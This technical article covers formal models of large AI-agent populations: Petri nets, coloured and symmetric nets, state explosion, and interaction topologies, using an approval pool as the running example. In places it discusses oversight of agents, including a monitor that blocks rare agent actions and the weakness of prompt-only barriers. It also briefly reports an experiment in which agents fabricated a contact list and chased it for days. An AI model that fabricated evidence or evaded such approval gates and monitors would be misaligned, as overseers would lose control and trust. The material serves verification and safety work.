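# Compact formal models of large populations of interacting AI agents

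## Agents as state machines, and why their combinations multiply

A formal model of a population of AI agents is a mathematical description of what the agents can do, alone and together, exact enough for a person or a program to prove statements about it. An AI agent is a program in which a language model (a system that produces text) chooses the next step of a task and carries it out with software tools, for example by running a command, editing a file or sending a message to another agent. Organisations often run many agents from the same design. A formal model can then describe the states and moves shared by every copy once, in an *agent template*, and leave the number of copies as a *population size*, written N. Much of the mathematics is older than language models. For example, the German computer scientist Carl Adam Petri analysed what are now called Petri nets in his 1962 doctoral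 dissertation.

The populations are already large. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) gives figures on its own use of agents. Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, put the number at about 30,000 agents at any one time in August on the company's main internal platform. Agents on the same platform may have different templates, so an analyst would first have to establish which are copies of one another.

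### What the model drops and what it keeps

The formal model describes an agent's situation as the surrounding software could record it: whether the agent is idle or busy, which messages are waiting for it, which permissions it holds, and which shared resources it occupies. It leaves out prompts, chains of reasoning, the wording of messages, and the inner workings of the language model. The result is a state machine, a finite list of states with the moves that lead from each state to others.

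Where the language model would make a choice, the state machine allows several moves, and the analysis must cover all of them. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism. It makes a proof independent of the prompt. If no sequence of moves leads to a forbidden state, then no text the language model produces can lead there either, provided that the real agent has no moves that the state machine lacks. That condition is plausible where ordinary software enforces the moves, for instance a server that refuses to run a command without a valid approval, but doubtful where the only barrier is an instruction in the agent's prompt.

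Nondeterminism can also cause false alarms, because the analysis may find a sequence of moves that no actual agent would choose. Someone then has to decide whether the alarm is false. A plain state machine has no probabilities either, so it doesn't distinguish a failure that would occur once in a century from one that would occur every morning.

The states and moves in the template may also be wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies on specifying and verifying the plans of language-model agents, reports one benchmark on which only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of a language model's translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the correct meaning. An analyst who writes the template by hand must also turn loose requirements into exact ones, and a valid proof about the template does not show that the analyst has done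 this correctly.

### "Never" and "eventually"

Verifying a property means showing that it holds in every possible run of the model, where a run is a sequence of moves from the starting state. Safety and liveness properties cover most of what an analyst wants to know. A *safety* property requires that something never happens, such as two agents writing to the same file at once or an agent reading customer data before it has authenticated itself. A *liveness* property requires that something eventually happens, such as every request getting an answer.

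Refuting a safety property takes different evidence from refuting a liveness property. A finite run that ends in the forbidden event refutes a safety property, and an engineer can replay it step by step. No finite run of a system that keeps going can refute a liveness property, because the required event could still occur at the next step. In a model with finitely many states, a counterexample to a liveness property is a run that reaches either a dead end or a loop the system can repeat forever, without the required event occurring.

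The literature on AI agents uses these terms more loosely. Dantas and colleagues apply "safety property" to any formula of temporal logic (a logic with operators such as "always", "until" and "eventually") over the sequence of an agent's actions and states, so their term covers some promises as well as prohibitions. They also define a plan as a finite sequence of actions. In a finite plan, "eventually" means by the last action, so a checker can determine at that point whether a promise was kept. A pool of agents that serves requests day and night has no last action, so the older distinction is more useful there.

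Testing can expose violations of either kind but cannot show that none exist, and this limitation is more serious at scale. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a monitor checks every action of Anthropic's agents on that platform before it takes effect, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. That is roughly 700 blocked actions a day. A test of a few thousand decisions would probably miss an event this rare.

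### Places, tokens and firing

In a simple example, N agents need approval before they act. Each agent is Idle, Waiting or Acting. An idle agent may request approval, which makes it Waiting. A waiting agent may start to act if one of K approvals is free, and it holds that approval while it acts. When it finishes, it returns the approval and becomes Idle again. An approval could stand for a reviewer's attention, a licence to change a live system or a slot in a queue of supervised jobs.

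A single state machine for the whole pool needs a state for every combination of the N agents' situations, and the list of states soon becomes unmanageable. A Petri net describes the parts instead, and the combinations follow from them. Its basic form, the *place/transition net*, consists of places, transitions and arcs. Places, drawn as circles, hold tokens, and transitions, drawn as boxes, move them. Each arc runs from a place to a transition or from a transition to a place. The tokens are indistinguishable, so the complete state of the modelled system is the number of tokens in each place, called the *marking*.

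Let W(p,t) be the number of tokens that transition t takes from place p, and W(t,p) the number that t puts into p, with zero where there is no arc. A marking M *enables* t if every place holds enough tokens for t to take:

M(p) ≥ W(p,t) for every place p.

An enabled transition may *fire*. Firing is one indivisible step, and it produces the marking M′ given by

M′(p) = M(p) − W(p,t) + W(t,p) for every place p.

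If a marking enables several transitions, any of them may fire next. The rule contains no clock and no order of precedence.

For one agent and two approvals the net has four places: Idle, Waiting, Acting and Approvals. It has three transitions: *request*, *start* and *finish*. Suppose that the agent has made its request and both approvals are free. In the order just given, the marking is (0, 1, 0, 2). The transition *start* takes one token from Waiting and one from Approvals. Both places have one to give, so the marking enables it. Firing it removes those two tokens and puts one into Acting:

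(0, 1, 0, 2) + (0, −1, +1, −1) = (0, 0, 1, 1).

The agent is acting and one approval is left. Now only *finish* can fire, and it leads to (1, 0, 0, 2), with the agent idle and both approvals available again. If the marking had been (0, 1, 0, 0), *start* could not have fired, because Approvals would have held no token. The arc from Approvals to *start* enforces the limit on approvals, so the model needs no separate rule for it.

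In a Petri net, a transition depends only on the places connected to it, which suits agents that work at the same time. Two agents that request approval at the same moment use separate places and transitions, so neither request affects the other. Partly for this reason, Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi (2025), in *Human-Artificial Interaction in the Age of Agentic AI*, chose Petri nets as a common notation for systems in which people and AI agents work together. One example joins a human operator, a conversational agent built on a language model and a swarm of drones, with a separate channel between each pair. The paper makes a conceptual case for the notation using small examples, which do not raise the problem of size that a swarm of thousands would.

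### The pool with every agent drawn separately

The most literal way to extend the net to N agents is to build a *replicated net*, a place/transition net that contains a separate copy of the template for each agent. Agent 1 has the places Idle₁, Waiting₁ and Acting₁. Its transitions form a ring in which *request*₁ leads from Idle₁ to Waiting₁, *start*₁ from Waiting₁ to Acting₁, and *finish*₁ from Acting₁ back to Idle₁. Every other agent has the same ring with its own labels. All the agents share a single place, Approvals, which has an arc to every *start* and an arc from every *finish*.

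The net therefore has 3N + 1 places and 3N transitions, or 31 places and 30 transitions for ten agents. Initially, each Idle place holds one token and the Approvals place holds K tokens.

The pool's central safety property, that no more than K agents ever act at once, holds because every *start* uses up an approval and only a *finish* returns one. The natural liveness property, that every waiting agent eventually acts, fails. With three agents and two approvals, agent 1 can make a request and wait while agents 2 and 3 take both approvals. Each time one of them finishes, it can make a new request and take the free approval before agent 1 does. The firing rule allows this to continue forever.

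Whether that counts as a fault depends on the real scheduler. If it grants approvals in order of request, the model is missing an important mechanism, the queue, and the analyst should add it. A lighter remedy is to assume *strong fairness*, meaning that any transition that becomes enabled infinitely often also fires infinitely often. Under this assumption, acting agents finish, approvals keep becoming available, and agent 1 must eventually get one. The proof then depends on the assumption, which somebody has to check against the actual software.

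The word "live" has its own meaning in Petri-net theory, where a transition is live if, from every reachable marking, some continuation leads to a marking in which it can fire. Every transition in the approval pool is live in this sense, because the agents can always finish their work, return to Idle and begin again. Agent 1 can still starve, because this kind of liveness guarantees only that the agent always has a possible way to act, not that it will act.

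### Counting the markings

The *state space* of a net is the set of all markings reachable from the initial one. For the approval pool it is possible to count them exactly. Let a be the number of agents that are acting. There are C(N,a) ways to choose which agents these are, where C(N,a) is the number of ways to pick a things out of N. Each of the other N − a agents is either idle or waiting, which gives 2^(N−a) combinations. The number of free approvals is then fixed at K − a and adds no further choice. Since a runs from 0 to K, the total is

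C(N,0) · 2^N + C(N,1) · 2^(N−1) + … + C(N,K) · 2^(N−K).

All these markings are reachable: let the chosen agents request and start, then let the others that should be waiting make their requests. With ten agents and two approvals, the sum has three terms:

- nobody acting: 1 × 1,024 = 1,024
- one agent acting: 10 × 512 = 5,120
- two agents acting: 45 × 256 = 11,520

Together they make 17,664 markings. Without the limit on approvals there would be 3^10, or 59,049, so the shared resource removes about 70 per cent of the combinations. A computer can list the remaining markings in well under a second.

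The relief does not last. With two approvals throughout, the net and its state space grow as follows.

| Agents (N) | Places | Transitions | Reachable markings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 9 | 26 |
| 10 | 31 | 30 | 17,664 |
| 20 | 61 | 60 | 61,341,696 |
| 100 | 301 | 300 | about 1.6 × 10^33 |

Going from ten agents to twenty roughly doubles the size of the drawing but multiplies the number of markings by almost 3,500. Computer scientists call this growth *state explosion*. With a hundred agents, a program that examined a million markings a second would need about 5 × 10^19 years to examine them all. For a pool of 30,000 agents with the same two approvals, the number of markings has 9,039 digits.

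Adding approvals or using a more realistic template would make the numbers larger. Three states are very few for an agent that reads, plans, calls tools, waits for replies and recovers from errors. If each agent had ten states and nothing restricted their combinations, ten agents would have ten billion joint states.

Combinations multiply even when the agents are independent. Suppose ten idle agents each make one request and do nothing else. They never compete for anything, yet their requests can occur in 10!, or 3,628,800, different orders, and the pool can pass through any of 1,024 markings, one for each set of agents that have already made their request. An exhaustive search has to visit every marking unless there are grounds for skipping some.

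### What a separate copy is good for

Many of these markings seem redundant if the agents are interchangeable. For example, in 45 of the 17,664 markings, two agents act and the other eight are idle, and these 45 differ only in which two agents act. One description could cover all 45. A coloured Petri net, whose tokens carry data such as an agent's identity, makes such a description possible, and symmetry reduction lets a search examine only one marking from each such group.

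Separate copies do, however, make a faulty transition easier to find. Suppose the person who draws the ten-agent net forgets the arc from *finish*₇ back to Approvals. Agent 7 then loses an approval each time it acts, so the pool is empty after it has acted twice. Once all ten agents have then made a request, no transition can fire. The shortest run to this dead end takes 16 firings, in which *finish*₇ fires twice without increasing the number of free approvals. A reader can identify the faulty transition from the run because its name includes the agent's number.

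*Analytical transparency* is how directly someone can read a property, a proof or a counterexample from the model and trace it to particular agents. In the replicated net, these are easy to trace but not always easy to read. A missing arc is already easy to overlook among nine correct copies in a net of 30 transitions, and a net for 30,000 agents would have 90,000 transitions, which nobody will inspect one by one.

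With a single shared template, the slip could not affect agent 7 alone. A missing arc would make every agent lose approvals, so the analyst would probably notice the fault sooner. But the template could not represent a pool in which one real agent behaves differently, because of a faulty tool or a compromised account, unless the analyst added that difference by hand. And if the tokens carry no identity, an analyst who follows a run to the dead end can see that approvals vanished but not which agents held them. The practical question is therefore how much an analyst can still trace and prove when one description replaces N copies.

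## Writing many agents as one coloured Petri net

A coloured Petri net keeps one copy of the agent template and moves each agent's label from the places to the tokens. In the replicated net, agent 7 is idle when the place Idle₇ holds a token. The coloured net has a single place, Idle, and agent 7 is idle when that place holds a token with the value 7. This value is the token's *colour*, and it can be any data, such as a number, a name or a pair of names.

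In early Petri nets, it was hard to increase a parameter such as the number of servers without major changes to the net, according to the introductory article *Colored Petri Nets*. In 1979 Hartmann Genrich and Kurt Lautenbach introduced nets with distinguishable tokens, so that one subnet could model several processes. Kurt Jensen's 1980 doctoral thesis introduced the first coloured Petri nets, in which different places can hold different types of data.

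### Colour sets, expressions, guards and bindings

Each place in a coloured net has a *colour set*, the set of values its tokens may carry. Each arc has an *expression* that determines which tokens move along it. Expressions may contain variables, and a *binding* gives a value to every variable of a transition. A transition may have a *guard*, a condition that the binding must satisfy.

Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, use the standard formal definition as the basis of a net that admits or refuses an agent's tool calls. A coloured Petri net is a tuple (P, T, A, Σ, κ, G, E, M₀) with these components:

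- P and T are finite sets of places and transitions with no element in common.
- A is the set of arcs, each from a place to a transition or from a transition to a place.
- Σ is a finite set of colour sets, and κ(p) is the colour set of place p.
- G(t) is the guard of transition t.
- E(p,t) and E(t,p) are the expressions on the arcs between p and t.
- M₀ is the initial marking.

A marking M now gives each place a *multiset* of colours, a collection in which the same colour may occur more than once. Write E(p,t)⟨b⟩ for the multiset that the expression produces under binding b, with the empty multiset where there is no arc. The marking enables t in binding b if the guard holds under b and

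M(p) ≥ E(p,t)⟨b⟩ for every place p,

where ≥ means "at least as many tokens of every colour". Firing then produces

M′(p) = M(p) − E(p,t)⟨b⟩ + E(t,p)⟨b⟩ for every place p.

This is the firing rule of a place/transition net with multisets in place of numbers.

### Folding the approval pool

To fold the replicated pool, the modeller first declares a colour set Agent = {1, …, N} and a variable x that ranges over it. The places Idle₁ to Idle_N become one place, Idle, with the colour set Agent, and the token that was in Idle₇ becomes a token of colour 7. The modeller folds the Waiting and Acting places in the same way. Approvals are interchangeable, so the place Approvals has a colour set with a single element, written •.

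The 3N transitions become three:

- *request* takes x from Idle and puts x into Waiting.
- *start* takes x from Waiting and • from Approvals, and puts x into Acting.
- *finish* takes x from Acting, and puts x into Idle and • into Approvals.

Initially, Idle holds one token of each colour from 1 to N, and Approvals holds K tokens. The net has 4 places, 3 transitions and 8 arcs for any N, so going from 10 agents to 30,000 changes only one number in a declaration. No transition needs a guard, but adding the guard x ≠ 7 to *start* would suspend only agent 7.

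*Colored Petri Nets* applies the same technique to a database protocol in which a coordinator asks workers whether they can commit a transaction. The workers share one module, and a token with a worker's identity marks that worker's state. A constant in the declarations sets the number of workers.

### Firing one binding by hand

Take ten agents and two approvals. Agent 3 is acting, agents 4 and 7 are waiting, and the rest are idle:

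- Idle: 1, 2, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10
- Waiting: 4, 7
- Acting: 3
- Approvals: one •

Under the binding x = 7, *start* needs a token of colour 7 from Waiting and a • from Approvals. Both are there, so the marking enables the binding. Firing it leaves 4 in Waiting, 3 and 7 in Acting, and nothing in Approvals.

The binding x = 4 was also enabled, but it can no longer fire because x = 7 used the last approval. With two free approvals, both bindings could have fired, in either order and with the same result. The binding x = 1 was never enabled because agent 1 was idle.

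A variable has the same value on every arc of its transition during one firing, so the agent that leaves Waiting is the agent that arrives in Acting. The value does not carry over to the next transition. When *finish* fires, x takes a new value from the tokens in Acting.

### Unfolding it again

Unfolding reverses the process. It creates a place for each pair of a coloured place and a colour, and a transition for each binding that satisfies the guard. The weight of each arc is the number of tokens of the relevant colour that the expression produces. In the approval pool, *start* with x = 7 becomes a transition that takes one token from Waiting(7) and one from Approvals(•) and puts one into Acting(7). This transition is the same as *start*₇ in the replicated net, except for its name.

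The number of places in the unfolded net is the sum of |κ(p)| over the coloured places. For the pool this gives

N + N + N + 1 = 3N + 1,

and the three transitions, with N bindings each, give 3N, as in the replicated net.

An *inhibitor arc*, a common extension, prevents a transition from firing while a place holds tokens. For example, it can stop a software update from beginning while any agent is acting. The unfolding spreads the tokens of Acting over N places, so *Methods for Efficient Unfolding of Colored Petri Nets* (Bilgram, Jensen and colleagues, 2022) adds one place that holds their total. The pool would then unfold to 3N + 2 places.

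The coloured net and its unfolding are *bisimilar*, meaning that each can match any step of the other and can keep doing so from the resulting markings. Anything proved about the order of events in one net therefore holds in the other. *Colored Petri Nets are Monoidal Double Functors* (2025) derives the same correspondence from category theory. The reachable markings also correspond one to one, so folding shortens the description but doesn't reduce the state space, and the ten-agent pool still has 17,664 reachable markings.

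### Why several variables are expensive

Each transition in the pool has one variable, so its number of bindings grows in proportion to N. Gu and Zhu give a general upper bound on a transition's bindings, which is the product of the sizes of its variables' colour sets. A transition with three variables, each ranging over 100 agents, can therefore have up to 100 × 100 × 100, or a million, bindings.

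Such a transition is easy to write. Suppose agent x may act only if two other agents, y and z, both endorse the action, and one transition takes x from Waiting and y and z from Idle. With 100 agents, a guard that requires x, y and z to be different leaves 100 × 99 × 98 = 970,200 of the 1,000,000 possible bindings, so it removes only about 3 per cent. If the two endorsers have the same role, swapping y and z changes nothing. The program ITS-Tools searches for such interchangeable variables, and treating the two orders as one case would halve the number of bindings to 485,100.

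*Explicit Model Checking Engine for Reachability Analysis of Colored Petri Nets* (Brandt, Højriis and colleagues) gives a small example of the effect, with six processes. The net has one place, whose tokens are pairs of processes, and two transitions. The place unfolds to 6 × 6 = 36 places, and the two transitions unfold to 156. One transition with three variables accounts for 150 of these (5 × 6 × 5), because its guard excludes one process as a value of the first variable and requires the other two variables to differ.

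The modeller can split the endorsement into two steps, with y endorsing x first and z endorsing x second. Each step has two variables and at most 10,000 bindings, so the total falls from about a million to 20,000. However, the split can introduce a deadlock. Suppose there are four agents, with 1 and 2 waiting and 3 and 4 idle. If agent 3 endorses agent 1 and agent 4 endorses agent 2, neither request can get a second endorsement. The single transition avoids this particular deadlock because it takes both endorsers at once. The right version depends on how the real software collects endorsements.

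Gu and Zhu also point out that the unfolded net can be exponentially larger than the coloured one, and that its set of reachable markings can be exponentially larger than the unfolded net. In the approval pool, the growth is mostly in the reachable markings, whose number rises much faster than N, while the size of the unfolded net grows only in proportion to N.

### Leaving the identities out

The third way to write the pool is as a *counted net*. It has the same four places and three transitions as the coloured net, but its tokens are indistinguishable, so a marking records only how many agents are idle, waiting and acting.

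| | Replicated net | Coloured net | Counted net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 3N + 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Transitions | 3N | 3 | 3 |
| Reachable markings (N = 10, K = 2) | 17,664 | 17,664 | 30 |
| Can a property name agent 7? | Yes, by its places | Yes, by its colour | No |
| Can agents carry different data? | Yes, in separately drawn copies | Yes, in their tokens | Only with extra places for each kind |

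If *a* of the *N* agents are acting, the number waiting can be anything from 0 to *N* − *a*, which gives *N* − *a* + 1 markings. For *N* = 10 and two approvals, *a* can be 0, 1 or 2, so the total is 11 + 10 + 9 = 30. With two approvals, any pool of at least two agents has 3*N* markings, so a pool of 30,000 has 90,000 instead of a number with 9,039 digits.

Once the net counts agents instead of identifying them, an analyst can no longer ask whether *every* waiting agent eventually acts, because the net does not distinguish an agent that has waited a long time from one that has just arrived. The analyst can still ask whether more than K agents ever act at once, or whether some agent eventually acts whenever at least one is waiting.

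The counted net gives exact totals for the approval pool because any waiting agent can take any free approval, so every run of the counted net corresponds to a run with identities. This is no longer true when a transition compares identities. Suppose each approval names the agent that will grant it, and no agent may approve its own request. If agent 7 is waiting and the only free approval is agent 7's own, the coloured net is stuck. The counted net has one token in Waiting and one in Approvals, so *start* can fire, and an analysis of the counted net would miss a deadlock in the real system.

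Brandt and colleagues build a net without colours from a coloured one and show that it can reproduce the token totals of every reachable coloured marking. Any totals this net cannot reach are also unreachable in the coloured net, and their program uses this to settle many queries without a full search. The construction cannot establish that a coloured transition can fire, because the net without colours may reach totals that the coloured net cannot. The unfolding program mcc can also produce the version without colours, and *Manual Reference Pages*, by Dal Zilio, lists the command for generating this "skeleton" of a coloured net.

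### Admitting exceptions

The agents in a real pool are rarely all alike. One may assign work to the others, some may have permission to change live systems, and one may have a broken tool.

If agents differ in a way that never changes during a run, the modeller can divide the colour set into *static subclasses*, for example Agent = Ordinary ∪ Privileged, and refer to them in guards and arc expressions. In the ten-agent pool, agent 7, the faulty agent that failed to return its approvals, gets its own subclass. The expression on the arc from *finish* to Approvals produces nothing if x is in that subclass and one • otherwise. The net then unfolds to the replicated net with the missing arc, including the run of 16 firings that ends in a deadlock.

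A *role colour* suits differences between agents that can change. Each token carries a pair such as (7, worker), and a transition can turn it into (7, orchestrator). Roles can also decide which transitions apply to an agent. *Strategies for Modeling Complex Processes using Colored Petri Nets*, by van der Aalst, Stahl and Westergaard, includes a model of a petrol station in which each car has an identifying number and is either Regular or Taxi. All cars wait in the same place, but a guard on the transition *Reject* excludes taxis, so only regular cars can be turned away.

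An orchestrator that follows a different procedure from the workers needs its own places and transitions. In the database protocol, for example, one token without an identity moves through the coordinator's states, while the workers share one module. One arc can send a message to all the workers because its expression produces a token for every colour in the set.

Exceptions increase the number of markings, even when they are easy to write, because they leave fewer agents interchangeable. In the counted net, an orchestrator that competes for the same approvals needs its own Idle, Waiting and Acting places. With ten agents including the orchestrator, the net grows from 4 places to 7 and from 30 markings to 73. If every agent is an exception, the net becomes the replicated net, with 17,664 markings.

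### Symmetric nets

A person can see that agents 3 and 8 are interchangeable in the approval pool, but this may be difficult to detect with software because expressions in a general coloured net can be programs. The widely used editor CPN Tools, for example, accepts functions written in a variant of the language Standard ML. Any of these functions could treat even-numbered agents differently, and a checker would have to analyse the code or try every colour to find out.

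Symmetric nets, formerly called well-formed nets, avoid the problem by restricting what modellers may write. *A Practical Approach To Verifying Structural Invariants In Colored Petri Nets* (Capra, 2026) explains that their colour sets are combinations of basic *colour classes*, each of which the modeller may divide into static subclasses or arrange in a circle. Arc expressions can refer to a variable, a whole class or subclass, and the next or previous element in a circle. Guards can test whether two variables are equal, whether one follows the other in a circle, and whether a variable belongs to a subclass. Modellers cannot do arithmetic on identities or use tests such as x < y.

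As a result, an expression cannot treat two agents in the same unordered subclass differently. Software can tell from the declarations which agents it may swap, without analysing code. It can then build a *symbolic reachability graph*, in which each node represents a group of markings that differ only by such swaps. The approval pool already satisfies the restrictions because it has one undivided class, the agents' arcs carry the expression x, and the whole class starts in Idle.

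The restrictions do not reduce what a modeller can express. Capra notes that every coloured net, in Jensen's original sense with finite colour sets, has an equivalent symmetric net. But translation cannot create symmetry that the system lacks. If a scheduler always prefers the agent with the lower number, every agent has a different position in the order. The translation would then have to put each agent in its own subclass, and no two agents in the resulting symmetric net could be swapped.

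### What unfolding software can handle

Most checkers for coloured nets have relied on unfolding because it lets them use existing methods for place/transition nets. The main measure of progress is the Model Checking Contest, an annual competition in which programs answer questions about a shared collection of nets within time and memory limits.

Bilgram and colleagues reduced the size of the unfolding with two techniques. *Colour quotienting* groups colours that lead to the same behaviour and unfolds each group once. *Colour approximation* computes which colours could reach each place and leaves out the rest. For instance, if agent 7 is an ordinary agent and roles in the pool never change, the colour (7, orchestrator) never occurs, so the unfolding needs no places for it.

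The combination unfolded 203 of 213 coloured nets from the 2021 contest, with a limit of five minutes and 15 GB of memory for each. Three other programs, MCC, ITS-Tools and Spike, unfolded 200, 193 and 170. The gain in the number of nets unfolded was small because the older programs already handled most of the collection, but the resulting nets were often much smaller. The combination never produced a larger net than a competitor, and in 45 cases it reduced the size by at least a factor of ten. The same checker was then run on each program's unfolded nets with 20,448 queries. It answered 77.9 per cent with the new unfoldings, 73.9 per cent with those from MCC and 72.0 per cent with those from ITS-Tools.

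Colour quotienting would put all N agents in the approval pool into one group, because they behave alike and no transition compares them. The program would then automatically unfold the model into the counted net, with 4 places instead of 3N + 1.

A later program from Aalborg, by Brandt and colleagues, explores the markings of the coloured net directly, without unfolding it, and generates bindings as it goes. This helps most where transitions have several variables. In the pool with two endorsers, a full unfolding has to allow for hundreds of thousands of bindings, but in a marking with one agent waiting and five idle, only 1 × 5 × 4 = 20 of them can fire. The program uses the tokens present to narrow down the values it tries.

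On 272 coloured models from the 2024 contest, with 32 queries each, direct search answered 7,291 queries and unfolding answered 6,697. Direct search also answered almost three times as many queries as unfolding within one second. Because the two approaches complement each other, running direct search for two minutes before the usual unfolding procedure, within the same one-hour limit, raised the share of queries answered from 82 to 91 per cent. These models come from many fields and are not populations of language-model agents, so the percentages are a weak guide to how a particular agent system would fare.

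*Model Checking Contest, Results for 2026* (Kordon, Dal Zilio and colleagues, 2026) reports that five of the six qualified programs accept coloured nets. One of the contest's new coloured models had 4 places, 3 transitions and 11 arcs, about the size of the approval pool. The size of a net's drawing is a poor guide to how hard it is to check, because the colour sets determine how much behaviour the net contains.

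### Tokens that contain nets, and tokens that change with time

In *nets within nets*, a token can itself be a Petri net, which suits systems that need more than fixed data on each token. An agent's token could contain the agent's work plan, with steps that fire while the outer net moves the agent between machines or grants it approvals. A coloured net could store the plan's current step as data, but the modeller would have to write the plan's transitions into the outer net instead of keeping them separate.

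Nets within nets are harder to analyse than ordinary nets. In elementary object systems, a basic type of net within nets, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a marking is reachable, according to *A "Symbolic" Representation of Object-Nets (Extended Version)* (2024). Restricting each place to being either marked or unmarked makes the problem decidable, but the number of states can still grow in proportion to 2^(n²) for n places, compared with 2^n for ordinary nets under the same restriction. For ten places, 2^n is 1,024 and 2^(n²) is about 1.3 × 10^30.

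*Stochastic dynamic coloured Petri nets* add time and chance. Mariken Everdij and Henk Blom developed them in the early 2000s at the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR to estimate the risk of mid-air collisions. HASH, which develops modelling software for Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research agency ARIA, describes in the programme's notebook what each feature adds to an ordinary net. Colours distinguish the tokens. Random firing delays make it possible to ask how often something happens, such as an agent waiting more than an hour for approval. Differential equations let a token's data change while it stays in a place:

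dx = f(x) dt + σ(x) dB.

The term f(x) dt gives the steady trend, and σ(x) dB adds random fluctuations. For an approval that expires, x could be the minutes remaining, with f(x) = −1 and no fluctuations. Once x reaches zero, a transition can withdraw the approval.

These nets can represent a physical process and the software that controls it in one model. Once tokens carry real numbers, there are infinitely many possible markings, so an exhaustive search no longer applies directly. The notebook relies on simulation for such models, including methods for estimating very rare events, and describes formal guarantees for them as an open research problem. The probabilities are only as accurate as the delays and rates the modeller supplies.

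### Modelling errors and their signs

A colour set without an upper limit can make even a simple net impossible to search exhaustively. The petrol station model by van der Aalst and colleagues has a counter that gives every arriving car a new number. If the approval pool numbered its requests this way, it would never return to an earlier marking, even with one agent repeating the same cycle. A modeller can recognise the problem when a search keeps finding markings that differ only in their numbers. An unfolding that creates a place for every integer would also never finish.

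The remedy is to keep only the data that affect a decision. For example, Gu and Zhu suggest representing an incoming email by its class instead of its text. Some nets with infinite colour sets still have a finite symbolic description. *Taking Complete Finite Prefixes To High Level, Symbolically* (2023) identifies a class of such nets, which have infinitely many reachable markings but need at most a fixed number of firings to reach any of them. A counter that goes up by one with each firing is outside this class, because higher numbers take more firings to reach.

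Limiting the counter can introduce a different error. Ranges are circular in the integer nets that Bilgram and colleagues define, so with the range 1 to 3, the number after 3 is 1. If request 1 is still open when a fourth request arrives, both requests have the number 1, and an approval meant for one could release the other. The modeller can detect this by checking whether any reachable marking contains two open requests with the same number.

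A model may also include identities that do not affect its behaviour. The basic approval pool does, and colour quotienting shows this by merging all the agents. These identities do no harm if the analyst needs only totals, although the counted net would then take less computation to search. If the real system has to return each reply to the agent that asked for it, the model needs a transition that matches the identity on the reply to that of the agent receiving it. Otherwise, agent 4 could receive agent 7's reply.

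A mistyped variable can have a similar effect. Suppose *finish* takes x from Acting but puts y into Idle. Agent 7 finishes its work, and a second agent 4 appears in its place. The number of agents remains correct, so checking the total doesn't reveal the error. It can be detected because some markings contain two tokens of the same colour, and because *finish* has N² bindings instead of N. With ten agents, the unfolded net has 120 transitions instead of 30.

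Modellers can also hide too much in the arc expressions. *Colored Petri Nets* points out that any place/transition net can be folded into a coloured net with one place and one transition, but the expressions would be impossible for a human to interpret. For the approval pool, the single place would hold the free approvals and tokens such as (7, Waiting), and a single transition, *step*, would contain three cases in code. The behaviour would be the same, but a counterexample would read "*step*, *step*, *step*", and a reviewer would have to find the limit on approvals in the program text. If the team can change an important rule without changing the drawing, the expressions may be hiding too much. The arc from Approvals to *start* takes up little space and lets a reader check the rule without running anything.

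## Encoding which agents can interact

In the approval pool, agents affect one another only by competing for approvals, and any agent can take any approval. In many real systems, an agent can send messages or delegate tasks to some agents but not to others. The *topology* of a system is the graph of these possible interactions, with a node for each agent and an arrow from x to y if x can directly affect y. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, counts any channel of influence as a link, including a message, a call to another agent's interface or a shared file.

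A small addition gives the pool a topology. Suppose that every request needs a colleague's endorsement as well as an approval. The transition *request* still moves x from Idle to Waiting, but it also puts the pair (x, y) into a new place, Inbox, whose colour set is Agent × Agent. The token (7, 3) means agent 3 has a request from agent 7. The new transition *endorse* takes (x, y) from Inbox and puts x into Endorsed, and *start* now requires x from both Endorsed and Waiting. The topology determines which pairs *request* may produce. Since y appears only on an output arc, agent 7 can ask itself for an endorsement unless the modeller adds a guard.

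### Writing the links

If any agent may ask any other, the guard x ≠ y is enough. If an agent sends the request to all the others at once, the modeller can use the expression (x, All − x), where All − x stands for every agent except x. With ten agents, one firing puts nine tokens into Inbox. Capra uses this form for messages that a node sends to all the others.

Encoding a ring requires a successor function. If Agent is a circular colour class and next(x) is the agent after x, the expression (x, next(x)) sends each request one step round the ring. This removes the variable y, so *request* has 10 bindings instead of 90. For a two-way ring, the modeller keeps y and adds the guard y = next(x) or x = next(y).

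A one-way pipeline is a ring with one link missing. In a general coloured net, the guard y = x + 1 describes it, provided that the numbering does not wrap around from 10 to 1. Symmetric nets do not allow this arithmetic, and under Capra's definition a modeller can either order a class or divide it into subclasses, but not both. The modeller can instead give each stage its own subclass and list the nine permitted pairs in the guard. In either version, *request* has no binding with x = 10, so agent 10 never leaves Idle. If the last stage should be able to act without an endorsement, the modeller has to add another transition.

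To represent a hierarchy, a token can carry a product colour such as (team, worker). Suppose an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to others, oversees three teams of three workers. Worker (t, w) may send a request to worker (t, w′) if w ≠ w′. Both pairs use the variable t, so the request stays within the team. The orchestrator has its own places, and separate transitions connect it with the workers.

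If an irregular network fits none of these patterns, the modeller can list its links in a relation R and use the guard (x, y) ∈ R. Alternatively, a place called Links can hold one token for each permitted pair. The transition *request* takes (x, y) from Links and puts it straight back, so it can fire only for pairs in Links. Both versions allow the same behaviour.

A shared place can also replace direct links. If *request* posts x on a common Board and any idle agent may take it, the net needs no pairs. This notation is shorter, but it still connects every agent that writes to the place with every agent that reads from it. Reid and colleagues describe an experiment in which one agent invented a list of 93 contacts and another created an empty file with the list's name. Four agents took the file as evidence that the list existed and spent four days searching for it. A topology based only on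 direct messages would have left out the connection through the file.

### Counting the relabellings

The topology also determines which agents are interchangeable. A relabelling leaves the graph unchanged if it moves every link onto a link. *Symmetric and Synchronous Communication in Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2007) gives the formal definition: an *automorphism* of a graph with links E is a permutation σ of its nodes such that

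(v, w) ∈ E implies (σ(v), σ(w)) ∈ E.

The counts below are for ten agents with the same template, apart from any orchestrator. Links are one-way, so a two-way connection counts as two.

| Topology | Rule for a link from x to y | Links | Relabellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | x ≠ y | 90 | 3,628,800 |
| One orchestrator, nine workers | x ≠ y, and one of them is the orchestrator | 18 | 362,880 |
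| One orchestrator, three teams of three | x ≠ y, and they share a team or one is the orchestrator | 36 | 1,296 |
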